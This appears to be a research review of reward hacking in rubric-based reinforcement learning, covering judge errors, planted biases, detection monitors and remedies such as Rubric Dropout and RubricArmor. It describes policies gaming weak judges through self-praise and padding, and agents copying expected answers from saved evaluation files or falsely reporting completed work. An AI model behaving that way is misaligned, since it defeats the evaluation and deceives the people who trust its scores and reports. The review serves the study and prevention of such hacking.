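Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measure the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades were not used in the reward.

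Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the judge newly credits a weekly report for its completion rate (weight 5), its main problem (3) and its list of next week's tasks (2). If the whole panel rejects the completion rate and accepts the other two, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. If at least one panel member accepts the completion rate, the exploitation rate is 0.

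| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level, because many of the untrained model's credits were already false. The panel judged that this model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria and that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited roughly another tenth. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and climbed by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

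Training with the weak judge still improved the policy's medical answers. The panel's score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, compared with a final score of 0.316 with the strong judge.

The panel consists of models, so the exploitation rate measures disagreement with stronger models. To check the panel, the researchers compared its members with experts on about 3,200 criterion labels per subject. The members' macro-F1 ranged from 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both subjects, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, and some of its 15–28% exploitation rate may be due to the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

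### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Report that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Gives the completion rate and compares it with last week's | Gives the rate but no comparison |
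| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that a supplier's delay caused the missed deadline | Mentions the delay and the deadline in separate sections, without linking them |
| The judge matches the topic and not the exact claim | 29.4% | Names the payment outage as the main problem | Mentions "technical difficulties" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of error types were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller model classified it, so these proportions depend on both models' judgments. The grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help much. A developer could instead split a compound criterion in two and divide its weight between the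 parts.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To isolate the second failure, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of the 432 prompts that had no tie in either comparison.

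The rubric-free judges also scored separate qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing for a model to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers nearly tripled in length.

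The drop in factual correctness seems to be partly due to answers making more claims. Under the rubric-free prompt, judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so an answer with three times as many claims would lose marks even if the same proportion were true. As answers to a question met more of the "contain this" criteria, they made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. A patient could still reasonably object to the extra false claims, but nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred.

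The conflict was milder on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The trained model won when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it on 33% of untied prompts, compared with 70% on the original questions. This is consistent with unbalanced rubrics causing the conflict, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

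Shortening the answers doesn't seem to be enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a variant with answers 42% shorter scored no better for appropriateness, and reweighting the criteria left the appropriateness score at 25.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and rewrites them as a structured protocol for the judge. When both models had the same length limit, ProRubric's answers beat those from ordinary rubric training in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.

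Penalties alone can make a model too cautious. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that rewarding models for avoiding unsupported claims led them to refuse more often and, in one case, to give much shorter answers.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

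gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric.

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write the answers it would give with the rubric, but without seeing it. Those answers make a good target because, even before training, the panel scored the model 0.75 on the medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't.

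With the strong judge, the gap kept closing throughout training, but with the weak judge it levelled off or widened again partway through. In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point fell within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it didn't show when the gap had stopped closing.

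Stopping at the right moment gained little in these runs. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of panel score, and stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13. The signal also can't show when the rubric omits something, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric. The gap kept closing even in the run whose answers the rubric-free judges rated worse.

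### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or exactly which of the judge's preferences the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

clean rubric score + 0.5 × b,

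where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track both parts. They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the bonus makes up enough of the reward and enough of the high-scoring answers contain the feature.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two datasets, and six of the eight runs showed hacking:

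| What the bonus rewards | Onset, instruction-following | Onset, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None | Step 68 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | None |
| Praise of the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, while the favoured words were about equally common in both. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that is more common in successful answers spreads before the bonus has much effect. The order in which hacking began fits this explanation in both datasets, but each has only three hacked runs.

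Some shortcuts are also harder to carry out. When told to use the fixed format, Qwen3-4B did so 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The fixed-format shortcut spread the most slowly after it began.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training raised this to 47.4 with the clean reward but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. The bonus of 0.5 was a crude, planted bias, but judges also reward self-praise without one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes high scores for answers that only claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Its stricter judge must quote supporting text for each content criterion, and the quotes are then checked.

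CHERRL can also be used to test methods for detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training log without seeing the split between clean score and bonus. Across six runs, its estimate of when hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

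### Paying for a stronger judge

Of the remedies, using a stronger judge most clearly reduces false credit. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the final exploitation rate in medicine from 65% to around 20%. Overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, also fell less, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

Training with a strong judge is expensive because GRPO needs a verdict on every attempt. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the strong judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

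### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge and changes which criteria count. At each training step, a program randomly removes a share of the criteria, often 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest. All attempts at a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A template that satisfies "the answer is well organised" then earns its reward only on the steps that keep that criterion.

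Under GRPO, dropping half the criteria halves every advantage on average, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that uniform change, so the remaining effect of dropout is noise. Suppose one attempt leads its group by 5 points because of a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. With independent 50% dropout, both leads average 2.5 points, but their standard deviations are 2.5 and about 1.1. Dropout therefore makes the reward least steady for attempts that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't established it as the mechanism.

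They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to questions from outside benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
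|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain is doubtful because a repeat of that run, which used the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Nearly every other result in the table comes from a single run. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

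Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model peaked at 67.5%, ten points above its average late in training with dropout. A developer who can find the peak would therefore gain more by stopping training there than by using dropout alone, and could also do both.

Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score by half a point. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts, lowered it by 1.2 points. Dropout is also weaker when two criteria express the same requirement, because independent 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping such criteria together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 again comes from comparing with the weak repeat run. Compared with the earlier run, dropping them together did worse.

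In the weekly report example, dropout sometimes omits the completion rate, a single heavily weighted criterion that the developer cares about. On those steps, a report that gives the rate as 92% isn't penalized. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension, but they haven't tested it.

### Attacking the rubric first

Using a stronger judge or dropout doesn't add criteria that are missing from a rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model write an answer that passes every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process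 runs for up to seven rounds.

In one example, the rubric's only criterion is whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is repaired by adding a criterion on location.

On nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in a single call. RubricArmor's figure fell to 71.69% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain didn't come from adding many criteria.

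Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 questions with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often narrowly. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.0% to 42.4%, while the next-best method reached 42.2%. RubricArmor led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the models trained with it relied less on padding. This is indirect evidence of less hacking, since the researchers didn't track how often the models exploited the rubrics during training.

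*ImpossibleRubrics* shows that results can depend heavily on the model that confirms the defects. It asks models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, then has Claude Opus 5 attack the rubrics. In one case, the evidence contained no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19, but the rubric gave full credit for stating that the probability of prevention was 0.0%. The attacker's answer scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that no figure could be derived scored 36. Across rubrics written by eleven models, such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. But on one fixed set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the rate ranged from 33% to 76% depending on which model checked for violations. A lenient checker in RubricArmor would leave many defects unfixed, and an overly strict one would add criteria that penalize harmless answers.

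An attacker that reads the rubric also tests it more harshly than training does, because a policy in training normally sees only its scores and can exploit only the gaps it happens to find.

### What is known about agents

Mahmoud and colleagues trained their models on single answers, as did the CHERRL, Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor studies. None of these models called tools or worked through a long task. There appears to be no published exploitation rate for multi-step agents trained on rubrics. Gandhi and colleagues, who trained DRACO's agents without any outcome signal, acknowledge that a policy inherits its judge's biases with no verifier to catch them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem for agents that operate screens.

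*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models multi-step tasks with tools and counts how often they exploit the evaluation process instead of doing the work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, did so substantially more often than its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage such behaviour in agents. The benchmark provides the closest measurements to date, but it doesn't test rubric rewards.

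*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is more directly relevant to a rubric's weaknesses, though it involves no reinforcement learning. It describes agents that improve through repeated edits, with a judge measuring the results. One edit matched the judge's phrasing without changing the substance, and the measured pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. In early runs, agents with access to the file system also found saved evaluation results, read the expected answer and copied it.

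An agent can read or change the evidence its judge relies on, which a model that only writes answers can't do, so the single-answer results may understate the problem. But tool logs can also expose a false claim that a judge of plain text would have to take on trust. Measuring the exploitation rate for agents would therefore require a panel with access to those logs and the final records. If an agent falsely reported a refund and the panel read only its closing message, all three members might accept the claim, and the credit it earned would be counted as honest.
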